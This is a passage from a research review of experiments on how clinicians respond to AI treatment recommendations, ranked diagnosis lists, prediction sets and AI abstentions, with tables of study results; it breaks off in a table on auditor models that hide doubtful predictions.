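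Physicians reacted similarly in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026), a later think-aloud study with 25 participants. Many were unsure whether to give one patient fluids or vasopressors, and all those who saw that most clinicians had not given vasopressors chose fluids. When the predictions for two plans were about the same, some physicians concluded that neither was clearly better, which *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* calls "acknowledging equipoise".

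The way a system combines its predictions may also matter. In *Bridging algorithmic prediction and clinical agency* (Kleinerman, Benrimoh and colleagues, 2026), 22 physicians chose among five antidepressants before and after seeing simulated AI predictions of recovery and side effects. They changed their choice in 26.3% of cases when they saw the raw probabilities, 15.8% when they saw a ranking with fixed weights, and 33.3% when they could adjust the weights themselves. They rated the adjustable version the most useful. But only about 19 cases per display had a recorded first choice, so those percentages amount to roughly five, three and six changed choices. Physicians also reported changing their minds much more often than was recorded; with the raw probabilities, 54.5% reported a change. This study did not measure whether the choices were correct either.

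### When experts graded the decisions

The best evidence on AI treatment lists comes from Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*. They recruited 228 US critical care physicians and gave each four to six written cases based on real patients, chosen for their complexity, such as conflicting signs. Five sepsis experts, who did not see the AI's output, had already rated each of the 14 to 16 possible plans for every case. A decision counted as optimal if it had the experts' top rating.

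Each physician saw one of three displays, chosen at random, and made one decision without AI. The model estimated the risk of death under each plan from the records of similar patients. One display showed the plan with the lowest risk, another showed the two or three plans with the lowest risks, and the third showed the one to three plans with the highest risks as options to avoid.

| Display | Optimal decisions | Expected if physicians had always followed the AI |
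|---|---|---|
| No AI | 47.1% | Not applicable |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Only the difference between the single recommendation and the options to avoid was statistically significant. The single recommendation was not clearly better than the list of options to consider (p = 0.14) or no AI (p = 0.077). Physicians who saw the options to consider did about as well as those without AI.

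Seeing the list changed what physicians chose. In the three cases where its advice was good, the share who picked a listed plan rose from 29.7% without AI to 57.2% with the list. In the three cases where its advice was poor, the share rose from 1.8% to 17.8%. The two increases did not differ significantly, so there is no clear sign that physicians could tell good lists from poor ones. The list did not prevent overreliance, although its designers had hoped it would.

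Physicians also moved towards the single recommendation whether it was good or poor. But when it was poor, many seem to have used it as a starting point and chosen a neighbouring plan, such as the same fluids with a different decision on vasopressors. These plans were optimal far more often than plans further away. Sivaraman and colleagues think that a simple recommendation let physicians give more attention to the patient. Several who saw the list complained of conflicting options, and one found it "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence". This resembles the difficulty that Redelmeier and Shafir described, although here it did not measurably worsen decisions.

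The explanation is plausible but tentative, because the researchers added the analysis of neighbouring plans after collecting the data. With only six cases, the result may also depend on how close the AI's recommendations happened to be to the best plans. A more basic error, such as recommending treatment for the wrong disease, may have no good neighbouring plan.

Most of LaRocco and colleagues' respondents wanted a list in cases like these, where several treatments are defensible and none is clearly best. The model's advice also tended to be weaker in these cases. In stored records of 6,928 patients, its recommendations scored better overall than the original clinicians' decisions, but not for patients whose viable treatments differed widely. A system that shows a list whenever treatments are hard to choose between would often show it when its ranking is least reliable.

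## Do ranked diagnoses help clinicians reach the right one?

A list of diagnoses can help a doctor only if it includes the right one and the doctor chooses it. Doctors working with AI systems that list diagnoses have scored higher in several recent trials, but those systems did more than list diagnoses. When researchers in Japan varied the list alone, overall accuracy barely changed, possibly because the benefit of good lists offset the harm of bad ones.

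### The same case with and without a list

In *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians* (2021), Harada, Katsukura and colleagues recruited 22 physicians at a university hospital. All read the same 16 case histories, which software had compiled from information real patients entered before a visit. Half the physicians, chosen at random, also saw the software's list of ten possible diagnoses. All the physicians had two minutes per case and could write down up to three diagnoses. An answer counted as correct if any of the three was right.

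The researchers deliberately chose eight cases in which the list included the right diagnosis and eight in which it did not.

| Cases | Correct with the list | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 57.4% | 56.3% |
| Right diagnosis on the list | 84.1% | 72.7% |
| Right diagnosis missing from the list | 30.7% | 38.6% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. If the effects in the last two rows are real, they cancelled out only because half of the lists lacked the right diagnosis. In that case, lists that included it in more than about 41% of cases would help on balance, and including it in 90% of cases would raise accuracy by about nine points.

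The study had 11 physicians in each group, so it could easily have missed a useful benefit. The 95% interval for the overall difference runs from 9.8 points worse with the list to 12.1 points better. This interval is probably too narrow, because the analysis treated all 352 answers as independent although each physician gave 16 of them.

Harada and colleagues also counted two kinds of mistake among the physicians who saw the list:

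- **Omission error:** the right diagnosis was on the AI's list, but the physician did not write it down. This happened in 14 of 88 answers (15.9%).
- **Commission error:** every diagnosis the physician wrote was a wrong one from the AI's list. This happened in 26 of 176 answers (14.8%).

Suppose the breathless man has heart failure. A doctor makes an omission error if she sees heart failure on the AI's list but leaves it out of her answer. She makes a commission error if the list lacks heart failure and she copies three of its diagnoses into her answer.

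Neither count shows that the list caused the mistake. Physicians without the list missed the right diagnosis in 27.3% of the cases where omission errors were possible, so the 15.9% may well be an improvement. Some commission errors would have happened without the list, because a doctor can think of the same wrong diagnosis as the software. *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* (2021), a second analysis of the trial by the same team, found that 55.1% of the diagnoses written by physicians who had not seen the list were on it, compared with 70.2% for those who had. The list therefore probably changed about 15% of the diagnoses written by physicians who saw it.

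Interns made commission errors in 25.0% of their answers, residents in 12.5% and senior physicians in 9.4%. Most interns said they looked at the list soon after reading the case, while most of the others formed their own ideas first. That could explain the interns' higher error rate, but only three interns saw the list.

### Gains from whole systems

Later trials used language models and found clearer benefits. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In 140 of these, an AI showed the doctor a list of diagnoses, updated during the conversation, with brief reasons and suggested questions and examinations. The doctors submitted up to three diagnoses per consultation. After statistical adjustment, these included the right one in 74.6% of consultations with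 the AI and 62.3% of those without it.

The suggested questions may have uncovered symptoms that the doctor would otherwise have missed, so the benefit can't be attributed to the list alone. Doctors in the comparison group had no reference works, which makes the AI look more useful than it would in an ordinary clinic. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, the system's maker.

The benefit seemed to come almost entirely from difficult cases. Accuracy rose 43.9 points in the hardest quarter of cases and fell 7.7 points in the easiest, but the true contrast is probably smaller. The researchers defined difficulty by how often doctors without AI had failed, and they had only a few such attempts for each case. A case could count as hard because those doctors happened to do badly, and it would then seem to improve with AI even if AI had no effect. The reverse applies to easy cases.

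Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested a version of GPT-4 instructed to rank five diagnoses and compare its analysis with the physician's. Seventy US physicians worked through up to six written cases. One group saw the model's analysis before answering. The other group answered first using ordinary reference works and could then revise. Graders gave points for the proposed diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

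Physicians who saw the AI's analysis before answering scored 85% on average. Those who first answered on their own scored 75%, then 82% after seeing the analysis. Some of that rise could come from taking a second look at the case. The AI alone scored 87%, which was not significantly different from either group's score with its help.

Goh and colleagues found no clear benefit from ordinary GPT-4 on the same cases. Everett and colleagues credit their better result to how the new system structured the collaboration, since the model alone did about equally well in both trials. That is plausible, but their participants were also more used to such tools, as only 8% had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial. Including a group that used ordinary GPT-4 would have helped separate the two explanations.

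The third study, *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025), compared clinicians' lists of diagnoses with and without help. In the 2023 preprint, the lists scored 3.74 out of 5 for appropriateness when clinicians worked unaided, 3.80 when they could use search and 4.06 when they could use the language model. The model's own lists scored 4.34. All three trials compared having an AI system with not having one, and none compared a list with a single answer from the same model.

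### Four displays for skin lesions

An older study, *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020), came closer to testing the display itself. In it, 302 people from 41 countries sorted images of pigmented skin lesions into seven diagnoses. More than half were board-certified dermatologists, and most of the rest were dermatology residents or general practitioners. They diagnosed each image unaided and then again with one of four kinds of support. The same neural network produced the first three kinds in the table.

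| Support | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI probability for each of the seven diagnoses | Rose from 63.6% to 77.0% |
| AI probability that the lesion is malignant | No improvement |
| Similar images with known diagnoses, found by the AI | No improvement |
| Share of 511 earlier human raters who chose each diagnosis | Improved |

The display evidently mattered, partly because the task was to name one of seven conditions, and a probability of malignancy can't distinguish melanoma from another skin cancer. That probability might have helped more if the question had been whether to take a biopsy. No group saw only the network's top diagnosis, so the study can't show whether the other six probabilities were worth displaying.

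When people who saw the seven probabilities changed their diagnosis, they almost always switched to the one the network ranked first. When they kept a diagnosis that the network hadn't ranked first, that diagnosis was usually ranked second or third. They therefore seem to have used the lower entries to check their own diagnosis. A dermatologist who had diagnosed a harmless mole might keep that diagnosis if the network ranked it second, but reconsider if it came sixth.

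The display helped experts only when they were unsure of their first diagnosis. When they were confident, they were usually right, and it made no clear difference. The least experienced raters gained the most. According to the review *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a 2024 meta-analysis of 12 studies of AI support for diagnosing skin lesions found a similar pattern, with the largest gains among clinicians who were not dermatologists. However, the meta-analysis covered AI support in general, not lists specifically.

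### The pull of first place

In practice, clinicians also favour the first item. Ba Srada, Bawazir and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, report on 102,059 virtual primary care visits in which the AI listed possible diagnoses. The clinician's diagnosis was on the list in 84.2% of visits and at the top of it in 60.9%. When it was on the list, it was the first item nearly three-quarters of the time.

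These figures measure agreement, not accuracy or how often the list changed a clinician's mind. Clinicians could see the AI's output before deciding, but many would have reached the same diagnosis without it, as the physicians without a list did in Harada and colleagues' trial.

In McDuff and colleagues' preprint, the model's list of ten included the right diagnosis in 59% of cases but put it first in only 29%. A clinician who always took the first item would miss the right diagnosis in the 30% of cases where the model ranked it lower, and a screen showing only the top answer would hide it. Newer models will have better figures, but the gap has not disappeared. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, a study of records for patients with acute poisoning, found that GPT-5.1 tended to put the right diagnosis on its list without naming it as the main one.

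There is some evidence that a list affects a doctor's second and third diagnoses more than the first. In the Japanese trial, 80.1% of first diagnoses were on the AI's list when physicians could see it and 69.9% when they could not, a gap of about 10 points. For third diagnoses, the gap was almost 19 points. Accuracy followed a similar pattern in the Spanish simulation. The AI clearly made doctors more likely to include the right diagnosis among their three, but the increase in correct first diagnoses, from 47.8% to 57.0%, could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

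This kind of help is most useful when the doctor still has time to investigate. If the list leads her to add heart failure as a second possibility for the breathless man, she can order a blood test for it. But if she must treat him at once and acts on her first diagnosis, the addition may not change the treatment.

A wrong ranking can mislead people even when the right diagnosis is displayed. Tschandl and colleagues repeated their test with 155 participants and altered the probabilities wherever the network had favoured the right diagnosis, so that a random wrong one came first. The display still included all seven diagnoses. The median participant's accuracy fell by 6.3 points with the altered probabilities, whereas it had risen by 9.5 points with the genuine ones. The altered probabilities affected people at every level of experience.

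### When the right diagnosis is missing

A list without the right diagnosis might do more harm, because nothing on the screen suggests the right one. Some clinical evidence supports this, but it is weak. In such cases, the Japanese trial found a gap of about eight points, which could be due to chance. In the Spanish study, when the AI's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it made it their own first diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). Doctors who could not see it gave the same wrong diagnosis in 19 of 47 (40%). The gap was 17 points after adjustment, but it could also be due to chance (p = 0.09).

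A larger experiment with lay participants shows the danger more clearly. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024), 600 people identified everyday photographs by choosing from 1,000 labels. One group had no AI. The others saw the model's top label with a confidence value, its top ten labels with confidence values, or a prediction set. Participants could always search for a label not on the screen.

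The researchers used effects such as blur and frost to make some photographs hard to recognise. The table shows results for two groups of the hardest images, one with longer prediction sets than the other.

| Display | Right label shown (sets averaging 30 labels) | Accuracy | Right label shown (sets averaging 91 labels) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 23.6% | – | 52.2% |
| Top label | 0% | 16.9% | 10% | 40.9% |
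| Top ten labels | 60% | 36.3% | 20% | 30.1% |
| Prediction set | 90% | 45.1% | 90% | 51.1% |

In the second group of images, the ten-label list usually lacked the right answer, and people who saw it did 22 points worse than people with no AI. They also did worse than people who saw a single label, even though that label was wrong nine times in ten. Differences in how much people searched may explain this. About 60% of those shown one label reported using the search tool to find a better match, compared with fewer than 30% in either list group. People look elsewhere when they see one implausible label, but they may assume a list of ten covers all the options.

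If doctors react the same way, a long differential diagnosis from a model that has missed the disease could mislead them more than a single wrong answer. Unlike these participants, however, clinicians can often recognise when a list leaves out an obvious possibility. Some physicians in the Japanese trial said they had sensed when a list was wrong, but 56% of the diagnoses they wrote in those cases still came from the list.

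### Prediction sets, short and long

The prediction sets did well on Zhang and colleagues' hardest images because they grew until they usually included the right label. Sets that large would be of little use to a doctor, who can't consider 91 diagnoses in an emergency. Distorting the images also invalidates the statistical guarantee of how often the sets include the right label, and sets that included it for 90% of the selected photographs might not do so for others.

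On easy distorted images, the displays ranked in the opposite order. Accuracy was 89.6% with the single label, 85.7% with ten labels and 79.5% with a prediction set, even though all three always included the right answer. The set had no confidence values, which may have made choosing harder. Across all the images, accuracy was 63% with the single label, 64% with ten labels and 66% with the set, compared with 41% without AI. So the best display depended on how often the model was right, and no display was much better overall.

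Showing people the right label often didn't lead them to choose it. On undistorted photographs, the right label was among those shown for about 60% of the wrong answers in the prediction-set group and 80% in the ten-label group. Harada and colleagues would call these omission errors.

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reached a more favourable conclusion, also with 600 lay participants. The main experiment used three tasks: naming an object in a photograph shown for about a fifth of a second, identifying the emotion in an online comment, and classifying a name in a sentence. Some participants had no help, some saw the model's three most likely answers, and some saw a prediction set that varied in length. The researchers matched the two kinds of list to include the right answer about equally often, and told participants how often.

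People were more accurate with prediction sets than with fixed lists of three on all three tasks. On the emotion task, accuracy was 59.1% with sets and 55.4% with fixed lists. When the researchers lengthened the sets on that task from an average of 2.49 answers to 2.77, accuracy fell to 56.9%.

Most of the advantage came from cases where the set contained only one answer. The experiment is therefore good evidence against always listing three options, but much weaker evidence on whether people benefit from a list when the model is unsure. It also had no group that saw only the top answer. The sets might have compared poorly with that, since the model's top answer alone was more accurate than people using the sets on two of the three tasks. In a clinic, as described earlier, one-item sets may also be wrong more often than the stated rate suggests.

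Participants chose an answer from the set about as often as the stated guarantee would suggest, for example 95% of the time when the guarantee was 94%. Their overall level of trust seems well judged, though they might still have chosen answers outside the set in the wrong cases. They also saw the correct answer after every decision, feedback that doctors rarely get so quickly.

### No single right way to use a set

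Prediction sets are hard to use partly because, as Hullman and colleagues argue, the best way to use them is not fully defined. If a model gives a calibrated 45% probability of pneumonia and the doctor knows nothing that the model doesn't, she can compare that number with the probability at which treatment becomes worthwhile. A set containing heart failure and COPD doesn't give her a probability for either condition, so she can't make that comparison.

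Suppose a clinician thinks a patient has a 50% chance of pneumonia, a 33% chance of heart failure and a 17% chance of COPD. The system then shows the set "heart failure or COPD", with a 90% guarantee. Here are two of the responses Hullman and colleagues describe, applied to this patient.

| What the doctor does | Pneumonia | Heart failure | COPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the listed diagnoses 90% between them, in proportion to her earlier estimates | 10% | 60% | 30% |
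| Treats the listed diagnoses as equally likely and ignores the rest | 0% | 50% | 50% |

The first response uses the doctor's own knowledge but wrongly applies the 90% to this patient, while the second ignores what she knows. A more cautious doctor might skip the probabilities and choose the treatment whose worst outcome across the listed diagnoses is least bad. Recent theoretical work shows that this is the best policy for someone who has only the list and wants to guard against the worst case. There is no equivalent rule for a doctor who wants the best results on average.

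In principle, a doctor could make better use of the set if she knew how often past patients with exactly the same set turned out to have each disease. No doctor remembers those frequencies, and when there are many possible diagnoses, few past patients would have had the same set. Hullman and colleagues also point out that a doctor who fully understood how a patient's findings relate to each disease would learn nothing from the set, so its value depends on how much the reader already knows.

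Clinicians may use a set to guide decisions about treatment or hospital admission rather than to pick a diagnosis. Hullman and colleagues cite interviews in which clinicians described using sets to rule out conditions that would make a treatment dangerous, or to identify patients who should stay in hospital. A doctor about to give the breathless man intravenous fluids for pneumonia would want to know whether the set included heart failure, which extra fluid could worsen. An experiment that scores only whether people name the right condition would not measure this benefit.

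### Evidence for and against each diagnosis

Another approach is to give the doctor reasons and leave the ranking to her. The computer scientist Tim Miller calls his version "evaluative AI". The doctor names a diagnosis she is considering, and the system sets out the evidence for and against it. If she asks about heart failure in the breathless man, it might list his swollen ankles in favour and his fever against. She could then ask the same about pneumonia. Miller argues that a recommendation pushes people to accept or reject it, while this design supports the way they already test ideas.

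Federico Cabitza and colleagues have proposed contrasting explanations, in which the system presents a case for each of two competing conclusions, like those of opposing lawyers, and the clinician judges between them. Unlike evaluative AI, this method does not require the clinician to have thought of both conclusions herself.

Both designs avoid steering doctors toward the first diagnosis listed, but if pneumonia is nine times as likely as heart failure, two arguments of equal length hide that difference. Language models can also write a persuasive case for almost any diagnosis, and a persuasive case for the wrong one could mislead a doctor, as seemingly supportive citations may have done in Chanda and colleagues' study.

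Tschandl and colleagues' display of similar images was an early test of showing clinicians evidence without a conclusion. It did not improve accuracy, and people took an average of 16.5 seconds to answer with it, versus 4.6 seconds with the seven probabilities. They also opened fewer of the images as the test went on. Other layouts might work better, but if doctors have to weigh evidence themselves, the benefit has to justify the extra time.

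Everett and colleagues combined a ranked list with this kind of evidence. Their system produced a table of candidate diagnoses that showed whether the physician, the model or both had proposed each one, with a short note on the findings for and against it. When physicians answered first and then consulted the AI, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The trial can't show how much the table contributed. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first could choose whether to open the table, and the system failed to display it in 10% of the cases where the physician answered first.

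The table's agreement column had another weakness. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 3% of the time when the model had worked alone and 48% of the time when it had already received the physician's answer. This happened even though the model was instructed to disregard that answer. A diagnosis marked "both" could therefore mean only that the model had copied the physician, who might mistake it for independent support. For agreement to be informative, the model would have to finish its list before receiving the physician's.

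## What do clinicians do when the AI declines to answer?

Hiding an AI's doubtful answers may help prevent overreliance, because a doctor can't copy a wrong answer that she never sees. In a study of 259 US clinicians, Jabbour and colleagues found only partial support for the assumption researchers usually make when they estimate this benefit, that a doctor who gets no answer will decide exactly as she would have without an AI. Hiding the model's wrong predictions restored most of the diagnostic accuracy that clinicians lost when they saw those predictions, but the clinicians left more patients untreated than they had with no AI.

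### Nine patients in respiratory failure

About three-quarters of the participants were physicians, and nearly all the rest were nurse practitioners or physician assistants. Each read nine online cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs cannot supply enough oxygen or clear enough carbon dioxide. For each case, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or COPD was the cause, and then chose treatments. At least four physicians had already reviewed each patient's record to establish the true causes.

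The clinicians had no AI for the first three cases. In the other six, 125 clinicians saw the model's scores for all three conditions. The remaining 134 saw the same scores, except that the message "the model defers to you" replaced some of them.

The study used 45 patients, each with one score for each of three conditions, for a total of 135 scores. Jabbour and colleagues chose 28 of these scores to hide. The model's average accuracy was 10% on those 28 and 91% on the other 107. The table covers decisions about the 28 hidden scores.

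| | No AI | Wrong scores shown | Scores hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Correct treatment decision | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treatment missed, among patients who needed it | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Treatment given, among patients who did not need it | 40% | 55% | 41% |

In their abstract, Jabbour and colleagues report that clinicians missed 18% more diagnoses and 35% more treatments when the model abstained than when they worked without AI. Both figures are relative. Clinicians missed 39% of diagnoses without AI and 46% when the model abstained, a rise of seven percentage points that could be due to chance. Missed treatments rose by 11 points, from 31% to 42%, which is statistically significant (p < 0.05).

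Wrong scores led to more unneeded treatments and more missed ones, and hiding the scores reversed only the first increase. Unneeded treatments rose from 40% to 55% when clinicians saw the wrong scores, and fell back to 41% when the scores were hidden. Missed treatments were about as common whether the wrong scores were hidden or shown.

Clinicians still benefited from the scores they saw when others were hidden. For the 107 conditions on which the model was usually right, treatment accuracy was 76% without AI, 81% for clinicians who saw every score and 83% for those who saw some deferrals. A crude average across both groups of conditions, weighted by the number of conditions in each, gives a treatment accuracy of roughly 73% without AI, 75% with every score shown and 77% with deferrals. A hospital might still reject deferrals if a missed treatment does more harm than an unneeded one, as it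 often would in respiratory failure.

### How much the design can support

Jabbour and colleagues chose which 28 scores to hide by comparing the model's predictions with the true diagnoses, which are not available to a system in clinical use. They did this deliberately, to separate the effect of the message from the quality of the hiding rule. A rule based on the model's own confidence would hide more correct scores and show more wrong ones, so the 77% is an optimistic figure for a real product.

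The order of the cases is a more serious problem. The cases without AI always came first, so the comparison with "no AI" also includes any effect of fatigue, practice or having a new tool on the screen. Comparing the two groups that saw AI avoids this problem, since both saw it in cases four to nine and were randomly assigned to see deferrals or not. Their rates of missed treatment were similar (41% and 42%), but the rate of unneeded treatment was 14 percentage points lower with deferrals. The study is therefore better evidence that deferrals prevent overtreatment caused by wrong advice than that they cause undertreatment.

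Fatigue alone probably does not explain the missed treatments. If fatigue had made clinicians careless, they should also have missed more treatments for the 107 other conditions, but they missed 15% of those treatments without AI and 11% in the deferral group. However, the visible scores helped with those decisions and could have hidden an effect of fatigue.

Clinicians also rarely saw a screen with all three scores hidden. The 28 hidden scores belonged to 23 patients, so in most of these cases a clinician saw one deferral next to two scores. For the breathless man, the screen might give 80 out of 100 for heart failure and 20 for COPD, with a deferral for pneumonia. Many of LaRocco and colleagues' respondents wanted a screen with only clinical data for unfamiliar patients. Jabbour and colleagues did not test that screen, and they did not show any group a summary of competing options, so their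 results can't show whether a doctor does better with a list than with a deferral.

### Why clinicians might treat less after a deferral

One of the two main explanations Jabbour and colleagues offer is that clinicians may read a deferral as a sign that the patient does not have the condition. Before continuing, everyone in the deferral group had to choose the correct meaning of a deferral from three options. The correct answer was that the model might or might not have detected the condition and was giving no input. But clinicians who understood this could still have forgotten it while working through a case.

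Their other explanation is availability bias, the tendency to judge something as more likely when it comes to mind easily. When the screen shows scores for heart failure and COPD but not for pneumonia, clinicians may pay less attention to pneumonia.

The treatment results do not fully fit either explanation. If clinicians took a deferral as "no pneumonia", or thought less about pneumonia, they should have given fewer antibiotics both to patients who needed them and to patients who did not. But unneeded treatments stayed at about 40%. The explanations fit the diagnosis results better, because unneeded diagnoses fell slightly, but the rise in missed diagnoses was not statistically significant. The estimates are also imprecise. The 95% interval for unneeded treatments after a deferral is 19% to 68%.

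Among the study's limitations, Jabbour and colleagues mention a third possibility, that clinicians needed more training with the tool. Their comparison by experience gives this some support. Among the 181 clinicians who had never used a decision support tool in practice, the rate of missed treatments was 43% after deferrals and 30% without AI. Among the 78 who had used one, the rates were 37% and 35%. The researchers didn't test these subgroup differences for significance, and the experienced clinicians were older and more likely to be men and physicians. They also missed more treatments than the others before any AI appeared, which accounts for part of the contrast.

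Training length made little difference to missed treatments, which rose by 10 points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants and by 11 among physicians. Wrong scores reduced accuracy more among the nurse practitioners and physician assistants, by 18 points compared with 10 for physicians.

Deferrals also made cases seem slightly harder. On a scale from 1 to 4, clinicians rated difficulty at 1.17 without AI, 1.20 with all scores shown and 1.27 with deferrals. If clinicians learned nothing from a deferral, the ratings with deferrals should have matched those without AI.

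### What a blank reveals about the patient

Jabbour and colleagues treated an abstention as neutral in their instructions, but an abstention can be evidence about the disease. Suppose that 40 of 100 breathless patients have pneumonia, and that a system abstains for 30% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of those without it. It would abstain for 18 patients, and 12 of them (67%) would have pneumonia, compared with 40% of all the patients.

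| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia | Share with pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| System abstains | 12 | 6 | 67% |
| System answers | 28 | 54 | 34% |

A doctor who knew only that the system had abstained should raise her estimate from 40% to 67%. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same result in terms of odds:

odds after abstention = odds before × (abstention rate with disease / abstention rate without disease)

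If the probability of disease is 40% and the AI abstains three times as often for patients with the disease as for those without it, an abstention changes the odds of disease from 40:60 to 2:1, a probability of 67%. If the two abstention rates were swapped, the probability would fall to 18%. An abstention leaves the probability unchanged only if the two rates are equal.

In practice, the AI is likely to decline at different rates for ill and healthy patients. Under Chow's rule, it declines when the predicted probability of illness falls in a middle band. If most patients are clearly healthy, those in that band are more likely than average to be ill, so a declined answer should increase the clinician's suspicion of illness.

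Something similar may have happened in Jabbour and colleagues' own study. They set the model's cut-off for each condition so that the share of patients it labelled positive matched the share who had the condition, which was 31% for pneumonia. If 31 of 100 patients have pneumonia, and the model labels 31 patients positive but misses 10 real cases, then 10 of its positive labels must be wrong. Half of its 20 errors are therefore in patients with pneumonia. If the model deferred on exactly those 20 patients, 50% of the deferred patients would have pneumonia, compared with 31% of all patients.

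The researchers set the cut-offs on other patients, so the match may not hold for the 45 patients in the survey. If it held roughly, a deferral was weak evidence of pneumonia, and clinicians who became less willing to treat were adjusting in the wrong direction. They could not have known this, because nobody had told them how often patients in past deferrals turned out to have pneumonia, a figure that a designer could put on the screen.

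Even then, the doctor should not simply adopt the 67%, because the table gives the right probability only for someone who knows nothing else about the patient. She has examined the patient, and some of the findings that made the system abstain have already influenced her opinion. If she then adjusts her own estimate by the full effect of the abstention, she counts those findings twice.

### Lay participants and a message that helped

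An experiment on wildlife photographs gave a more encouraging result. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked 198 lay participants whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Some of the animals were barely visible in the distance. A model had declined to classify any of the 80 photographs because its confidence was too low, but participants did not know this. Each person saw 20 photographs with each of four versions of the screen, in shuffled order.

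| Screen | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No message | 58.4% |
| "AI model deferred" | 61.9% |
| Model's prediction | About 56% |
| Deferral message and prediction | About 59% |

The deferral message raised accuracy by 3.5 points compared with no message (p < 0.001). Bondi and colleagues suspect that people took the message as a sign that the photograph was difficult and looked more carefully, but this is a guess because the study did not record how long people took. Clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study also rated cases as harder when they saw deferrals, but they were no more accurate than when unaided.

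Several differences between the studies could explain this. The wildlife task had one yes-or-no question, and a deferral left nothing else on the screen to distract from it. Half of the photographs contained an animal, so the deferral gave no hint about the answer. Participants could also search the photograph again after seeing the message, whereas a clinician with a written case can't order another test. One kind of mistake, such as missed animals, could also have increased without showing in the overall accuracy. Bondi and colleagues do not expect the result to hold across datasets, uses and levels of expertise. Two Serengeti specialists who took the same test also did better with the deferral message, though the other effects differed.

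Showing the prediction made participants' decisions worse because the photographs the model got wrong were also harder for people. When participants saw no message, they agreed with the model on 69.6% of the photographs it had classified correctly and 44.9% of those it had got wrong. A prediction can only change the minds of people who would otherwise disagree with it, and there were more of them when it was wrong.

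Declining to answer does not necessarily make users rate a system lower. In *Know What Not To Know* (Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues, 2023), 108 lay participants decided whether short phrases described a laptop or a jacket. For the ten ambiguous phrases, such as one about wanting quality regardless of brand, the software gave one group the right label, another the wrong label and a third no label. Participants classified 76% of those phrases correctly with the right label, 42% with the wrong label and 69% with no label. All three groups, including the one given wrong labels, rated the software's performance, competence and trustworthiness about equally.

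More than half of the people given wrong labels reported that the suggestions had not influenced them. Papenmeier and colleagues' experiment had no group without software, so it can't show whether an abstention changes behaviour compared with having no AI. It also doesn't show whether clinicians would remain as tolerant of blanks if they saw them for months and on cases with consequences.

### When hiding an answer is worth it

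These experiments allow a rough estimate of how unreliable an answer must be before hiding it helps. If showing a correct answer raises accuracy by some number of points and showing a wrong one lowers it by some other number, hiding is better whenever the answer's chance of being right is below

loss from a wrong answer / (loss from a wrong answer + gain from a right one)

| Study | Gain from a right answer | Loss from a wrong answer | Hide if the chance of being right is below |
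|---|---|---|---|
| Papenmeier and colleagues (lay, phrases) | 7 points | 27 points | 79% |
| Bondi and colleagues (lay, photographs) | 5.1 points | 8.7 points | 63% |
| Jabbour and colleagues (clinicians, diagnoses) | 6 points | 8 points | 57% |

In Bondi and colleagues' full test set, the model was correct on 57.7% of the photographs it deferred on, so hiding those predictions was sensible by this measure. The clinical threshold is the least certain of the three because it assumes that clinicians do as well when a correct score is hidden as they would alone, and Jabbour and colleagues hid too few correct scores to test this. All three thresholds also treat every mistake as equally bad, and they would shift if people's willingness to follow the system changed with its error rate.

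Still, the comparison shows that one confidence threshold can't suit every task. Where people are easily misled and gain little from correct advice, as with the phrases, a system should withhold answers that have a 75% chance of being right. The same policy would hide a lot of useful advice from the clinicians.

### Simulated clinicians and unequal groups

A hiding rule could also disadvantage some patients. If a model is less accurate for older patients, the rule may withhold more of their results, leaving doctors with AI help mainly for younger patients. But withholding those results could instead protect older patients from the model's mistakes.

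Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, studied this using emergency department records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center and a Boston hospital. One model predicted at triage whether a patient would die or need intensive care. Another predicted at discharge whether the patient would return within 30 days. The system hid predictions that separate "auditor" models flagged as likely to be wrong or highly uncertain.

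The researchers took the original clinicians' decisions from the records and used a program to simulate how they would have responded to the AI, so no clinician took part. The simulated clinician changed a decision only if the model predicted a worse outcome than the clinician had predicted. The program always accepted this warning for patients who were elderly, took several medicines, had at least five chronic conditions or came in with a severe complaint, and accepted it 20% of the time for everyone else.

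Each score below is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who had the bad outcome received a higher risk rating than one who did not. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The last column gives the range across three kinds of auditor.

| Task and hospital | Clinician alone | AI alone | Every prediction shown | Doubtful predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, Vanderbilt | 0.772 | 0.868 | 0.796 | 0.773–0.784 |
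| Triage, Boston | 0.804 | 0.881 | 0.837 | 0.806–0.811 |
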